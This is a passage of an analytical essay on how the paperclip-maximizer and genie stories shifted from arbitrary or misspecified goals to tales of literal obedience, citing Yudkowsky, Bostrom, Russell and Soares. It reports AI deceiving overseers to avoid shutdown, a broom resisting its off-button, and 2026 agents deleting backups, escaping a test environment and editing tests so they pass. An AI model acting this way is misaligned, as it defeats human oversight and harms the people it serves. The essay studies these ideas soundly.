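Both settings rank the explosion above the rescue, and neither takes account of whether the mother lives. But without the device, a rescue is 10,000 times more likely than an explosion, so the explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if the device favours it by a factor of more than 10,000. The steep setting does, with a factor of a million, but the gentle one favours it only by a factor of nine. This also explains how a device with no malice can produce a terrible outcome. An extreme setting makes ordinary likelihood almost irrelevant, and in most of the futures where she moves furthest, something violent has happened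 to her.

The mother stays inside on most runs, say 99% of them. If the gentle setting keeps one in a hundred of those runs, it raises her chance of rescue only from 1% to about 9%. The owner could do much better by keeping just one in 100,000 of those runs, while still giving little weight to how far she goes once she is out. Her chance of rescue would then be about 99%, and the chance of an explosion would be below one in a thousand.

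Even that setting protects her only from improbable disasters. Suppose the device waits until the fire is out before measuring, and that on half of all runs the mother dies and firefighters later carry out her body. If the device keeps those futures as readily as it keeps a rescue, she is 50 times more likely to be carried out dead than to come out alive. This happens in Yudkowsky's draft wish about the rescue worker, and it requires no extreme selection. The result also depends on the real chances, which the owner may not know. If the gas main is already leaking and has a one in ten chance of exploding, even the gentle setting makes an explosion 90 times more likely than a rescue.

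So the harm depends on how hard the device selects as well as on what the wish leaves out. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with hard selection. He also imagines more powerful genies that increase the distance by setting off a nuclear weapon or throwing the mother out of the Solar System. Someone who accepts his account of such genies could decide to build only weak ones, but they would have to give up outcomes that only a powerful genie could bring about, and persuade everyone else with an Outcome Pump to keep theirs on a low setting too.

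### Does a safe genie need all of morality?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed a wish that seems to avoid the problem: "I wish for you to interpret my wishes how I interpret them." Another reader answered that much of this interpretation doesn't exist yet. People may never have considered the case the genie has to decide, and their answers can depend on the order of the questions or how well they slept.

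A third reader thought this mattered less than it seemed. Suppose someone wishes for a long life, and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie may well choose wrongly, but the person would hardly mind. Being turned into a colony of fungus would matter a great deal to them, but the genie could easily work out that they wouldn't want it.

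This is a good reply to the demand for an *entire* human morality. If the hardest judgements are usually the ones that matter least, a genie could get many of them wrong and still be safe. But it would still need the easy judgements, of which there are a great many, including most of Yudkowsky's examples about the mother. The reader also assumed that the genie was trying to follow the person's preferences, whereas the Outcome Pump follows only its setting, however obvious those preferences may be.

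Another reader would have used the Pump anyway, because the mother would otherwise burn to death. An unsafe wish can be worth making when the alternative is bad enough. But the owner in the story doesn't know the worst the device can do, and someone replied that with a very capable AI the possible harm is almost unlimited.

### The Golem Genie

All these stories assume that the wisher knows what a good result would look like. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" knew that he wanted his son alive and could have said so in a few words. In a thought experiment by two writers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, the wisher does not know what a good result would look like.

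In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that promises to return in fifty years. People must then give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If they have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after a creature from Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. Their example of a golem polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper comes from a novel by Terry Pratchett.

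The genie is a stand-in for a machine far more capable than people, and they consider what such a machine might do with several well-known moral theories:

- Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that each repeat a single blissful experience.
- Told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.
- Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. People's actual desires conflict, both with one another's and within the same person, and changing them could be easier than fulfilling them.
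- Told to obey a list of rules, it would have to break one whenever two of them conflicted, and it would have no guidance wherever the rules were silent.

More careful wording would not fix any of these cases. A philosopher could spend decades refining the statement that pleasure is good and get the same result, because the fault is in the theory. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that people like to believe they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. He thought this was self-deception, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous".

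The argument is weak where it moves from philosophers' disagreements to the fate of the universe. A counterexample in ethics shows that a theory gives a repugnant answer in at least one case. That is a reason to worry about enforcing the theory everywhere and forever, but it doesn't establish that every theory would produce a disastrous world. Muehlhauser and Helm offer the genie only as an aid to intuition, before they turn to evidence from psychology and neuroscience. They recommend theories based on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In 2003, Bostrom had suggested asking a superintelligence to work out something similar.

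Muehlhauser and Helm trace the trouble to two properties of the genie. Its *superpower* lets it find efficient methods that nobody expected, and its *literalness* means that it recognises only precise specifications and lacks common sense. Literalness makes this the genie story that best fits the literal reading, but it is an assumption of the story, so the story cannot be evidence that a real machine would be literal. Outside the story, they argue that common sense is a collection of human psychological adaptations, which an artificial mind would not necessarily have. This is a reason to think that a literal machine is possible, but it does not establish how probable one is.

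Readers disagreed about whether the genie story was useful. A commentary published by the IEET, a technology think tank, called it a clever thought experiment and treated it as a way to argue that AI could bring about doomsday. A reader who commented on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* found the genie "forced" and wasn't sure that it clarified anything. The complaint had some merit because the story combines two problems. Giving the genie common sense would prevent many absurd results, but people would still have to decide what they wanted it to do with the universe.

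### The genie that knows but doesn't care

One objection to all these stories is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely be clever enough to know what people mean. If it thought that "make people happy" meant attaching everyone to a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, it would probably be just as confused about engineering and strategy, and a machine that confused could not take over the world.

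By 2013 people on LessWrong were answering with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online post that sets out Yudkowsky's view, applies the idea to the dopamine drip. The AI understands people's protests. It knows that the drip isn't what its programmers wanted and that they now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. It goes ahead because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

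The critic can reply that the programmers should simply have told the AI to do what they mean. The usual answer is that they have to give this instruction before the AI can understand it. Suppose they start with a fairly simple AI that will later improve itself. They have to translate "do what we mean" into criteria that it can already apply. If they get the criteria slightly wrong, the AI will work towards the wrong thing as it improves, and it will keep those criteria for the same reason that a paperclip maximizer keeps its goal. Eventually it may understand what the programmers meant better than they did, but it will still judge every proposed change, including a change to what they really meant, by the criteria it already has. The programmers could have asked a superintelligence how to write better criteria, but they had to write them before one existed.

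This argument is sound for the machine it describes, which gets a fixed goal before it understands people. It is much weaker if the machine gains a good understanding of people before its goal is settled, or while programmers can still correct it, because they might then be able to use that understanding to set the goal. They would still need a way to make the machine act on what it understood.

"Doesn't care" can also mean two things. Suppose the programmers want people to flourish and give the AI the goal of raising dopamine levels.

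In one sense, the AI doesn't care what the programmers intended. It knows that they wanted people to flourish, but it raises dopamine levels anyway because it is completely devoted to the goal they set. This is the design-error reading, in which the programmers could have prevented the disaster by setting a better goal.

In the other sense, the AI doesn't care about *the goal its programmers set*. They train it to raise dopamine levels, but it ends up with a different goal, perhaps filling the world with the clear plastic tubing that appeared in all its successful trials. It knows that they wanted people to flourish and that they chose dopamine as the measure, but neither fact changes its goal. On this failed-training reading, a better measure might not have helped, since the AI never acquired the one it was given.

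The argument about the order of events concerns the first sense, because it depends on the programmers' criteria becoming the AI's goal. The slogan's wording fits the second sense at least as well, and the word "genie" adds to the confusion. In a story, a wish is both the instruction and the only apparent goal. A real machine's builders may set its goal long before a user gives it an instruction, and the machine could follow one without following the other.

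The Golem Genie is indifferent only in the first sense, because it enforces whatever theory it is given. The Outcome Pump also follows its setting exactly, whatever its owner intended, but only half of the slogan fits it, because the pump doesn't know anything.

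## How did both stories come to mean obeying orders too literally?

Nobody wanted paperclips in Bostrom's 2003 paper, but his 2014 book added someone who did. Before the end of that year, other writers were comparing machines like the one in the book with genies and King Midas. Over the next few years, people who told the paperclip story mostly still described a programmer who set a bad goal. The idea of a machine obeying a plainly worded order to the letter seems to have come at least partly from the genie story.

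### The paperclip factory

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose job is to manage a factory. Its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips.

A factory has an owner and customers, so this time "some of the paperclips produced would be part of the intended outcome". The builders wanted paperclips and got far too many. This is still the design-error reading, because the fault is in the final goal, which the AI had before it started work. But it is easy to turn that goal into an order from a factory manager.

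The arbitrary-goal reading appears in the same chapter, with calculating the digits of pi as the example instead of making paperclips. Bostrom repeats his claim that simple goals are easier to build into an AI than human values. He warns that the first superintelligence may have a goal of this kind unless people make a special effort.

He also returns to whether a more modest target would help. Like the 32-paperclip agent in his earlier paper, an AI with a fixed target can never be certain that it has succeeded. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, it keeps making more, and if the goal is exactly a million, it keeps counting them. Accepting anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 leaves the same doubt. Bostrom then considers an AI that adopts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. But the first plan it thinks of might be to use every available resource to make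 success as likely as possible, which would also meet the 95% threshold.

Each of these machines interprets its target correctly. Setting a precise number doesn't help in Bostrom's examples, though it ought to if literalness were the problem. He leaves room for other remedies, such as penalizing plans with very wide effects on the world, but thinks it is much easier to believe one has found a remedy than to find one.

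### What the AI may understand

Bostrom calls it *perverse instantiation* when an AI meets its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his main example, the goal is to make people smile, and the AI paralyses their faces into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Giving the AI a conscience also fails, because if its goal is to avoid feeling guilty, it can remove whatever part of itself produces guilt.

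Bostrom then imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence would surely know that nobody meant this. He answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its final goal is to make people happy, so their intentions matter to it only as a means to that goal. It might study those intentions so it can pretend to share them until nobody can switch it off.

This proviso excludes the usual literal-instruction reading, in which the machine mistakes the words for the intent. But Bostrom's wording makes it easy to read him that way. His imaginary reader says "when we asked it to make us happy", while his reply is about code that programmers wrote to represent a goal. Taking a request too literally requires a listener, and there is none when programmers write a goal into a machine.

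Early summaries of the book included both the design-error reading and the literal-instruction reading. One that the IEET published in 2014 gives the design-error reading, in which the programmers make "even a minor error" in specifying the AI's goals. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group that discussed the book that December, describes perverse instantiation as a case where "the AI does what you ask". The notes keep Bostrom's proviso, so in their version of the literal-instruction reading the machine understands what was meant but doesn't care. They also remark that genies are most famous for perverse instantiation, mention Midas, and trace the idea in stories about AI back to Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* of 1947.

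One member of the group thought a single sentence could solve the problem by asking an AI to make ten paperclips and then nothing more, without killing anyone or stopping the world from going on as usual. The member argued that any perverse way of carrying this out would disturb the world, and that an AI that couldn't understand "without killing people" presumably couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. The member knew that an AI's original goal would not be an English sentence, but thought that anyone able to specify the paperclips should be able to specify the rest. The argument works well for a machine that gets its goal by understanding a request, but is weaker for one whose makers must define the goal themselves, because a paperclip is far easier to define than the world going on as usual.

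In the popular press, an account could move from programmers defining a goal to someone making a request within two sentences. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* gives Bostrom's definition, which includes the programmers who defined the goal, and then illustrates it with what might happen "if one asks an AI" to make a person smile.

### King Midas and the missing variables

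The most influential comparison with Midas comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In *Of myths and moonshine* (November 2014), he described a system that controls *n* quantities but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those quantities.

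A small invented case shows why. Midas has 100 kilograms of matter, and a machine can turn each kilogram into either gold or food. If *G* is the gold and *F* the food, then

G + F = 100

If the machine's score is *G*, its best choice is to make 100 kilograms of gold and no food. The score doesn't penalize food directly, but each kilogram of food takes the place of a kilogram of gold. If the score were *G* × *F*, the machine would make 50 kilograms of each. Russell's "often" matters because a quantity that the objective ignores goes to an extreme only when moving it there helps the score. If the food came from fields that nobody could turn into gold, changing those fields would not raise the machine's score.

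Russell then calls this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His technical argument is about a design error, since he presumes that a human designer specifies the utility function. The comparison instead suggests an instruction taken too literally, because Midas says something and a god takes him at his word. The verb "ask" can describe both specifying a utility function and making a wish, which makes the comparison easy to grasp but also makes it easy to miss the change from a designer to someone making a wish.

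People who quoted Russell's passage chose how much of it to include. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces it with the reference to the genie at the end. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted it in a 2017 talk but stopped just before that reference.

Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015) comes close to the literal-instruction reading, since it places the trouble in how people put the problem to the machine. It summarises a lecture by Russell on the difficulty of expressing a problem so that software will not go astray, and adds that a genie's third wish is always "Please undo the first two wishes." Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021) describes one of Russell's BBC lectures in a similar way. The sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowned because he "didn't specify any limits", and the moral is about businesses that pursue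 narrow objectives.

The Future of Life Institute (2017), a think tank concerned with AI, warned that to find out what people want "you can't merely go by what they say", because people leave out obvious preferences, such as not wanting to eat gold. This warning also treats the danger as one of following instructions too literally. The suggested remedy fits that reading, since machines would learn people's unstated wishes by watching what they do, as a care robot might learn what matters to a retired man.

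In another article from the Future of Life Institute, someone asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and the robot cooks the cat. The article explains that the robot "doesn't understand" that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. This reverses Bostrom's proviso. A better model of its owner would help a robot that cooks the cat out of ignorance, but a robot that knows how the owner feels and cooks the cat anyway needs a different goal. Russell, whom the article quotes, explains that a robot can be brilliant and destructive because "it's the wrong objective", and he doesn't mention any failure to understand.

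### Mickey Mouse's program

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) told an audience at Google about the sorcerer's apprentice in the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic".

To make the comparison work, he replaced the spell with a computer program. Mickey writes a rule for scoring outcomes, and the broom searches for actions with high expected scores. The score might be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. This looks like a safely limited goal, because filling a second cauldron wouldn't raise the score.

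But the broom cannot be certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. In Soares's example it is 99.9% sure, and another bucket would make it a little surer, perhaps 99.95%:

Stop: 0.999

Fetch another bucket: 0.9995

The broom fetches the bucket. Water on the floor doesn't lower the score, because Mickey left it out. If he subtracted 0.01 for a wet floor, another bucket would lower the total to 0.9895 and the broom would stop. He would then have to do the same for everything else he cares about. The flood happens because the score leaves out things he cares about and because the search keeps going for even the smallest improvement.

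Mickey also tries to stop the broom and fails, which Soares considers realistic for a machine that can predict the effects of being shut down. A programmer could add a button that, once pressed, makes the broom score points for being suspended instead. The broom would then have a reason to press the button itself or keep people away from it, depending on which goal was easier to achieve. Soares describes an attempt to balance the scores so that the broom gains nothing from either. The resulting broom behaves as if it assigned zero probability to anyone pressing the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve a software update that deletes the button as useless code.

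All this is the design-error reading, which doesn't depend on how Mickey speaks to the broom. Soares criticises the idea that people could simply tell an AI to follow some moral rule. In a footnote to the transcript, he makes nearly the same point as Bostrom's proviso. A system may learn a great deal about human language and concepts, but that knowledge need not "leak out" and change its objective. The film shows nobody writing code, and it is much more memorable than the footnote.

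In Nautilus' 2018 interview *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, Soares said that the broom fulfils its task "all too well". Mickey succeeded in aiming it, and things still went badly. Soares thought the separate difficulty of pointing a very capable system in any chosen direction was more important. The broom, the best-known image from his talk, cannot illustrate that difficulty because it does pursue the score that Mickey wrote.

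### Newspapers, a game and an economist

Press versions of the paperclip story kept the programming but often left out the proviso. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, the journalist Angela Chen (2014) describes a machine "programmed with the seemingly harmless, and ethically neutral, goal" of getting as many paperclips as possible. It makes itself smarter, buys and steals more paperclips, and perhaps turns the earth into a factory. Chen blames "bad programming", which is the design-error reading. She also attributes to Bostrom the view that the danger comes from a powerful agent that "lacks common sense". That fits his book if it means that the agent doesn't act as a sensible person would. But many readers would probably take it to mean that the agent doesn't know what people take for granted, which contradicts the proviso.

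Bostrom could leave out both the programming and the factory when he told the story aloud. The NZ Herald reported that he told an audience in Santa Fe about a superintelligence "whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible". That sentence gives no reason for the goal, so it fits the reading in which the goal is arbitrary.

*Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 game by the designer Frank Lantz, also has no badly worded order. The player acts as the AI, starts by clicking a button that makes one paperclip, and eventually uses up the universe. The player keeps making paperclips because that is how the game measures progress. This too is closest to the arbitrary-goal reading, and it lets people feel the pull of a pointless goal without an explanation of where the goal came from.

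The economist Joshua Gans probably meant this game when he mentioned "a popular iPhone game" about the problem. In his *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), someone "programs and switches on" an AI with the goal of producing paperclips. This is the design-error reading again, though the person is now a little closer to being a user.

Gans was more interested in whether the disaster would follow. The AI must gain power over people to take their resources, and he assumes that it can improve itself only by creating what is in effect a new AI. A new AI built to acquire power could overpower the old one, so the old one would have the same control problem that people have. A sufficiently clever paperclip maximizer would foresee this and not switch the new AI on. Gans accepts that his argument fails if the AI can improve itself directly or is confident that it can control the new AI. The argument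 also looks weak if the new AI would still have paperclips as its final goal and seek power only as a means, because the original would then have little to lose.

His argument doesn't depend on the person who switched on the AI, and it would apply equally well to a machine that got its goal by accident.

### Machines that take orders

By 2026 people were giving tasks to AI agents in ordinary language, and the genie story had become a way to describe using them. Schneier and Raghavan begin with three incidents from that year. An agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all the backups. A model taking a hacking test escaped its test environment and broke into another company. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

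Schneier and Raghavan read the genie story as a warning about literal instructions, comparing AI agents to a creature that grants a wish "exactly as worded". They worry about an AI agent that clears a backlog of insurance claims by denying them all, and one that edits the tests instead of fixing the program. They also say that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context of a request. Bostrom, by contrast, assumed his machine would have this kind of understanding and still expected a disaster.

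Their examples don't all fit the comparison. Denying every claim may satisfy the words of an order to clear the backlog, but literal obedience doesn't explain why the backups were deleted, because no wording of a routine task obviously called for that. Their proposed "genie coefficient" would measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. That could help anyone choosing an agent, but it wouldn't identify the cause of the departure. An agent that misread the request, one that understood and disregarded it, and one that acquired a strange goal in training could all have the same coefficient.

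Two readers who commented on the essay both thought the problem lay in the request, but they disagreed about whether better wording would help. One suggested telling the agent not to do anything that no reasonable person would want. The other thought no rewording could work, because language is too vague.

Other recent tellings add an order to the paperclip story itself. In O'Connell's 2026 newspaper version, a stationery company instructs the AI, and the Italian site TecnoAndroid describes an order carried out to the letter. The 2025 profile of Bostrom in which the AI is given a paperclip factory to improve comes close to doing the same.

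The older reading has not disappeared. In the blog post *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes people giving a capable AI "one objective". He calls the story a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, which is the design-error reading. He then argues that the resulting world might be richer than people expect, with science, exploration and perhaps friendship among the machines. Without a central authority to enforce the goal, machines that spent more effort on copying themselves and less on paperclips would gradually take over, and paperclip-making might survive only as an inherited habit.

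### Why the order came in

None of these writers explains why the story changed, so we can only infer the reason from how they told it. The most likely explanation is that listeners want to know why a machine would make paperclips at all. A teller can answer that its makers chose a poor measure of success, or that training gave it a goal they never chose, but either answer requires explaining how people build AI. It is simpler to say that someone told it to. That answer suggests a user giving orders to a finished machine, which resembles a story most people already know, the one about the genie. The genie story supplies the literal obedience, the regret, and the moral that people should choose their words carefully.

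The verbs fit this explanation only partly. In the paperclip versions of 2014 to 2018, people usually "program" the machine or "give" it a goal, but "ask" already appears in some of them. *Superintelligence 12* raises the question of how to "ask for ten paperclips", and Gans supposes that someone might "ask the AI to produce only a set number". Both had first described the machine as having a goal, and Gans doesn't mention genies, so "ask" may sometimes have been a loose way of saying "set a goal". By 2026, O'Connell's company "instructs" its AI, so the paperclip story now opens the way the genie story does.

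A short telling does not strictly need someone to give an order. Bostrom's sentence in Santa Fe is shorter than almost any other version, and nobody gives an order in it. Schneier and Raghavan had a whole essay to describe something else but still used a wish. Writers may therefore include an order or a wish more to explain where the goal came from than because they lack space.

Two simpler explanations are also possible. Later writers may have followed Bostrom, who put the AI in a factory that was supposed to make paperclips. Or people may have adapted the story to the machines they were using, which by 2026 took requests in ordinary sentences.

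Dates could help separate these possibilities. If many people were telling the paperclip story with a spoken order before 2014, Bostrom's factory cannot have started the change. If such versions were rare until chatbots became popular in late 2022, chatbots explain the change better than anything about storytelling does. If long, careful versions include the order as often as brief ones do, the need for a quick explanation probably had little to do with it. The dozen or so tellings here are too few, and were selected too unsystematically, to decide between these possibilities.

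## Were the authors misread, or did they change the story?

Yudkowsky has complained for years that people misread the paperclip story. He is right about the version in which somebody orders paperclips, because nobody gives that order in his early emails or in Bostrom's 2003 paper. But he has also come to say that the story was about an AI that ends up with a different goal from the one its makers gave it, and the surviving early texts don't contain that lesson. Bostrom has less reason to complain, since he put the AI in a paperclip factory himself in 2014.

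### A goal that nobody chose

The earliest complaint may be in an entry called "Paperclip" on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles in the mid-2010s. He objected that the popular press had sometimes turned the idea into a story about an AI that runs a paperclip factory and takes over the universe. He pointed out that a factory is an unlikely place to find the most advanced AI. More importantly, the paperclip was not "an explicit goal somebody foolishly gave an AI", and it need not even be a goal people could understand.

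He suggested two ways a research laboratory might end up with such a machine. The AI might fail to keep what its makers thought was its utility function, or the makers might give it a poorly specified rule for learning what to value. Either way, the arrangement of matter that best satisfied the AI would happen to be a tiny string of atoms shaped like a paperclip.

An AI that drifts from a well-chosen goal is close to the failed-training reading, while one that faithfully follows a bad rule for learning values is closer to the design-error reading, because its makers wrote the rule. The Arbital entry therefore excludes the factory owner who wanted paperclips, but not programmers who made a mistake in their specification.

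In December 2018 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the original idea was an "utter alignment failure", in which a superintelligence ends up with a utility function that seems "randomly-rolled" to us. This description again doesn't specify how the failure happens.

On another occasion he contrasted the original meaning with a "misunderstood and widespread" one. In the widespread version, the first AI with human-level general ability arises in a paperclip factory. Because AIs in this version carry out orders mechanically, it does what people had in mind but does too much of it. In the original version, as he now described it, the problem with handing the future to just any superintelligence is that its utility function may be best satisfied by a world we would consider almost worthless, "even from the most cosmopolitan standpoint".

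A cosmopolitan in this sense doesn't insist that future civilisations be made up of creatures with ten fingers, and would be glad to see very strange minds flourish. A galaxy of paperclips would still disappoint them, because nothing in it would flourish. This is the arbitrary-goal reading, and it fits the texts of 2003 well. It doesn't depend on training, or on anyone having tried to give the AI a better goal.

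### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky's 2018 post also explains why he imagines molecules rather than office supplies. He wrote that the AI's "maximum utility per gram" happens to come from tiny structures resembling a paperclip. An AI that maximizes the number of some kind of object has a reason to make each one as small as its utility function permits.

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI to make useful stationery, but the AI ends up valuing a certain bent shape and counts every object with that shape equally, whatever its size. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a paperclip weighs about a gram and a molecule with the same bend weighs 10⁻²¹ grams.

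Ordinary paperclips: 1 ÷ 1 = 1 point per gram

Bent molecules: 1 ÷ 10⁻²¹ = 10²¹ points per gram

The AI makes molecules, and nobody who saw the result would guess that the laboratory had wanted stationery.

An AI that starts with several interests can still fill the universe with one kind of object. Suppose the AI also values staple-shaped molecules, each worth as much as a bent molecule, but the smallest staple-shaped molecule weighs twice as much. If the AI simply adds up its points, a gram of staples earns half as many as a gram of bent molecules, so it makes no staples.

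However, the result depends on the scoring rule. An AI that multiplied the number of staples by the number of paperclips would make both, like the machine that scores gold times food for Midas. One that valued long conversations or working hospitals couldn't meet its goal with a single molecule. One LessWrong reader asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles are more likely than paperclips or anything else, and another asked whether every superintelligence with an inner misalignment must be a squiggle maximizer. The arithmetic shows what happens when failed training leaves an AI with a goal that very small, simple objects can satisfy, but it gives no reason to think that every such superintelligence would have that kind of goal.

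### The posts of October 2022

On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky wrote about the story again on Twitter, this time connecting it with inner alignment. In the conversation that followed, he called the familiar account "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and said the lesson people drew from it "is false and not valuable".

The following January, a reader asked on LessWrong what was wrong with the usual story, since Bostrom's book and several popular introductions to AI risk used it or something like it. Another reader suggested separating two lessons. One is that people may ask an AI for something stupid and get it, which isn't very useful advice. The other is that an AI which does exactly what its makers specify will optimize their measure of success until the measure no longer tracks what they wanted, so the specification has to be extremely precise.

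Yudkowsky's verdict fits the first lesson better than the second. Bostrom's smiling faces and Soares's flooded workshop both illustrate the second lesson, and neither depends on a foolish request. If a machine really has the goal its makers wrote down, a mistake in that goal can be disastrous.

Yudkowsky could reply that the "if" is the weak point, because nobody knows how to give a very capable AI a chosen goal. Soares made a similar point in 2018, when he said the more important problem was the difficulty of pointing a capable system in any particular direction. If laboratories can't make an AI pursue the goal they write down, writing down a better one won't help much. That is a good reason to call the second lesson incomplete, but not to call it false.

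One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that nobody is going to build a paperclip maximizer, so people who take the story literally may dismiss it and decide that AI poses no serious danger. They might reasonably think the solution is to ask for fewer paperclips.

Even people who accept the complaint may still describe the problem in terms of requests. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post inspired by Yudkowsky's regret over the example, blames his original formulation for a "common bastardized version" of the story. It then warns that, however precise our wording, we don't know how to ask for ten paperclips without getting a massacre.

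### A new name on the wiki

By 5 April 2023, editors of LessWrong's wiki had renamed the "Paperclip maximizer" entry "Squiggle maximizer". They also replaced the paperclips in its opening definition with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and added a historical note.

In the first wording of the note, LessWrong presented inner alignment failure as "the originally intended lesson", without attributing the claim to anyone. In that reading, people had given the AI some other goal, and its internal processes had settled on one that seems completely arbitrary to us. The note was later edited to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that this was the intended lesson.

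The correction matters because no text from 2003 states this intention. Yudkowsky's account of what he had in mind is evidence, and he is better placed than anyone else to remember it, but he gave it from memory many years later. Readers could not have known that from the first wording.

Both wordings also leave out the arbitrary-goal reading, which the early texts support most. They offer a choice between an AI that somebody told to make paperclips and an AI that acquired an unintended goal through its internal processes. The arbitrary-goal reading doesn't depend on either, but a reader who rejects the first would naturally accept the second.

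Below the note, the editors kept much of the older argument. The renamed LessWrong entry still has a sentence about the danger of AIs with "apparently innocuous values", which suits paperclips much better than molecular squiggles, and it still describes making paperclips as a very minor human value. In one of its examples, an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts all available matter into computers. In another, an AI with the goal of increasing the number of smiles, as a measure of human happiness, covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Somebody might deliberately choose either goal. In both examples the AI pursues the goal it has, and the harm results from what that goal leaves out.

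LessWrong still has a second entry under the old name, "Paperclip maximizer", last updated in October 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and others define the maximizer by the number of paperclips it expects to produce. They list it under the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and none of the ideas they use it to illustrate depends on how the AI got its goal. So Yudkowsky's own definition also fits an AI that somebody deliberately built to make paperclips.

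### What the early texts can settle

The early texts support Yudkowsky's denial, since neither he nor Bostrom originally told a story about a factory owner's careless instruction.

The reading Yudkowsky affirms is harder to find. His emails don't describe makers who gave the AI one goal and got another. In 2004 he used the maximizer to show how a goal could stay fixed, which makes it a poor illustration of a goal departing from what its makers intended.

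According to one later account of the March 2003 discussion, Yudkowsky also named a machine that could be superhumanly effective, permanently hostile and not conscious. This was AIXI-tl, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. The design fixes that goal in advance, and the agent learns better ways of getting reward. If Yudkowsky had this machine in mind, he was thinking of an agent whose objective was alien to us, but not one that had failed to acquire the objective its makers set.

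The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" came later still. Hubinger and colleagues introduced them in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The idea could have come earlier than the terms, and Yudkowsky's Arbital entry and 2018 post already come close to it. But when the wiki describes the original lesson as one of inner alignment, it puts an older idea into newer terms. It also leaves out the Arbital entry's badly specified learning rule, which would usually count as a failure of outer alignment.

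In 2023, Yudkowsky offered $200 for a lost mailing-list post. He described it as being about "losing control of an AI's utility function", which is then most efficiently satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. If a post like that turned up from before March 2003, it would show that the story included both the loss of control and the molecules from the start. It still might not settle how control was lost, because programmers can lose control of a utility function by writing it badly, or by writing it well and getting a machine that doesn't follow it.

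It's also possible that Yudkowsky told Bostrom one version in conversation and Bostrom published another. One LessWrong reader suggested this, along with the simpler explanation that Bostrom invented the example and Yudkowsky misremembers. Or the two men may have used paperclips to illustrate different failures, which would explain why each has a reasonable claim to the story.

Judging by the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky first made a point about arbitrary goals and later added a more specific explanation of how an AI might get one. The explanation is compatible with the original point, and he may have had it in mind all along. But readers who didn't find it in the 2003 texts were not misreading them.

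### Does it matter what the story first meant?

Some LessWrong readers objected to the new name on different grounds. They argued that a paperclip maximizer, as usually understood, is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, while a squiggle maximizer has a goal that nobody would have chosen. The two ideas teach different lessons, and renaming one as the other loses that difference. One reader complained that the editors were removing the ordinary concept from the record by relabeling old posts. Another thought the familiar story was good for beginners even though nobody believed it would happen exactly that way.

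The best argument for the new name is that "paperclip maximizer" keeps leading people to the wrong lesson, whatever anyone meant in 2003. Listeners ask who wanted the paperclips, when in the second idea nobody did. This is a reason to give the second idea its own name, but not to take the old name away from people who still need it for the first. LessWrong has more or less done this by keeping both entries.

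Bostrom's factory is a good story about a badly chosen goal, and people can use it that way whatever Yudkowsky originally meant. The story's origin does matter when someone uses it as evidence of what Yudkowsky or Bostrom believed. A critic who says that they expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand simple orders is making a claim about the past, and has to support it from what they wrote.

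Another reader wondered why Yudkowsky, who had a popular blog and thought the survival of humanity was at stake, would let almost everyone misunderstand his best-known example for a decade and then post an unclear tweet about it. The delay was shorter than that, since he had complained on Arbital and again in 2018, and the factory version appeared in Bostrom's book only in 2014. Still, these corrections were much less prominent than the story itself. Another LessWrong writer blamed the habit of always using paperclips as the example. People who hear several different examples of the same idea are unlikely to misunderstand them all in the same way, and the differences help them work out what the speaker meant.

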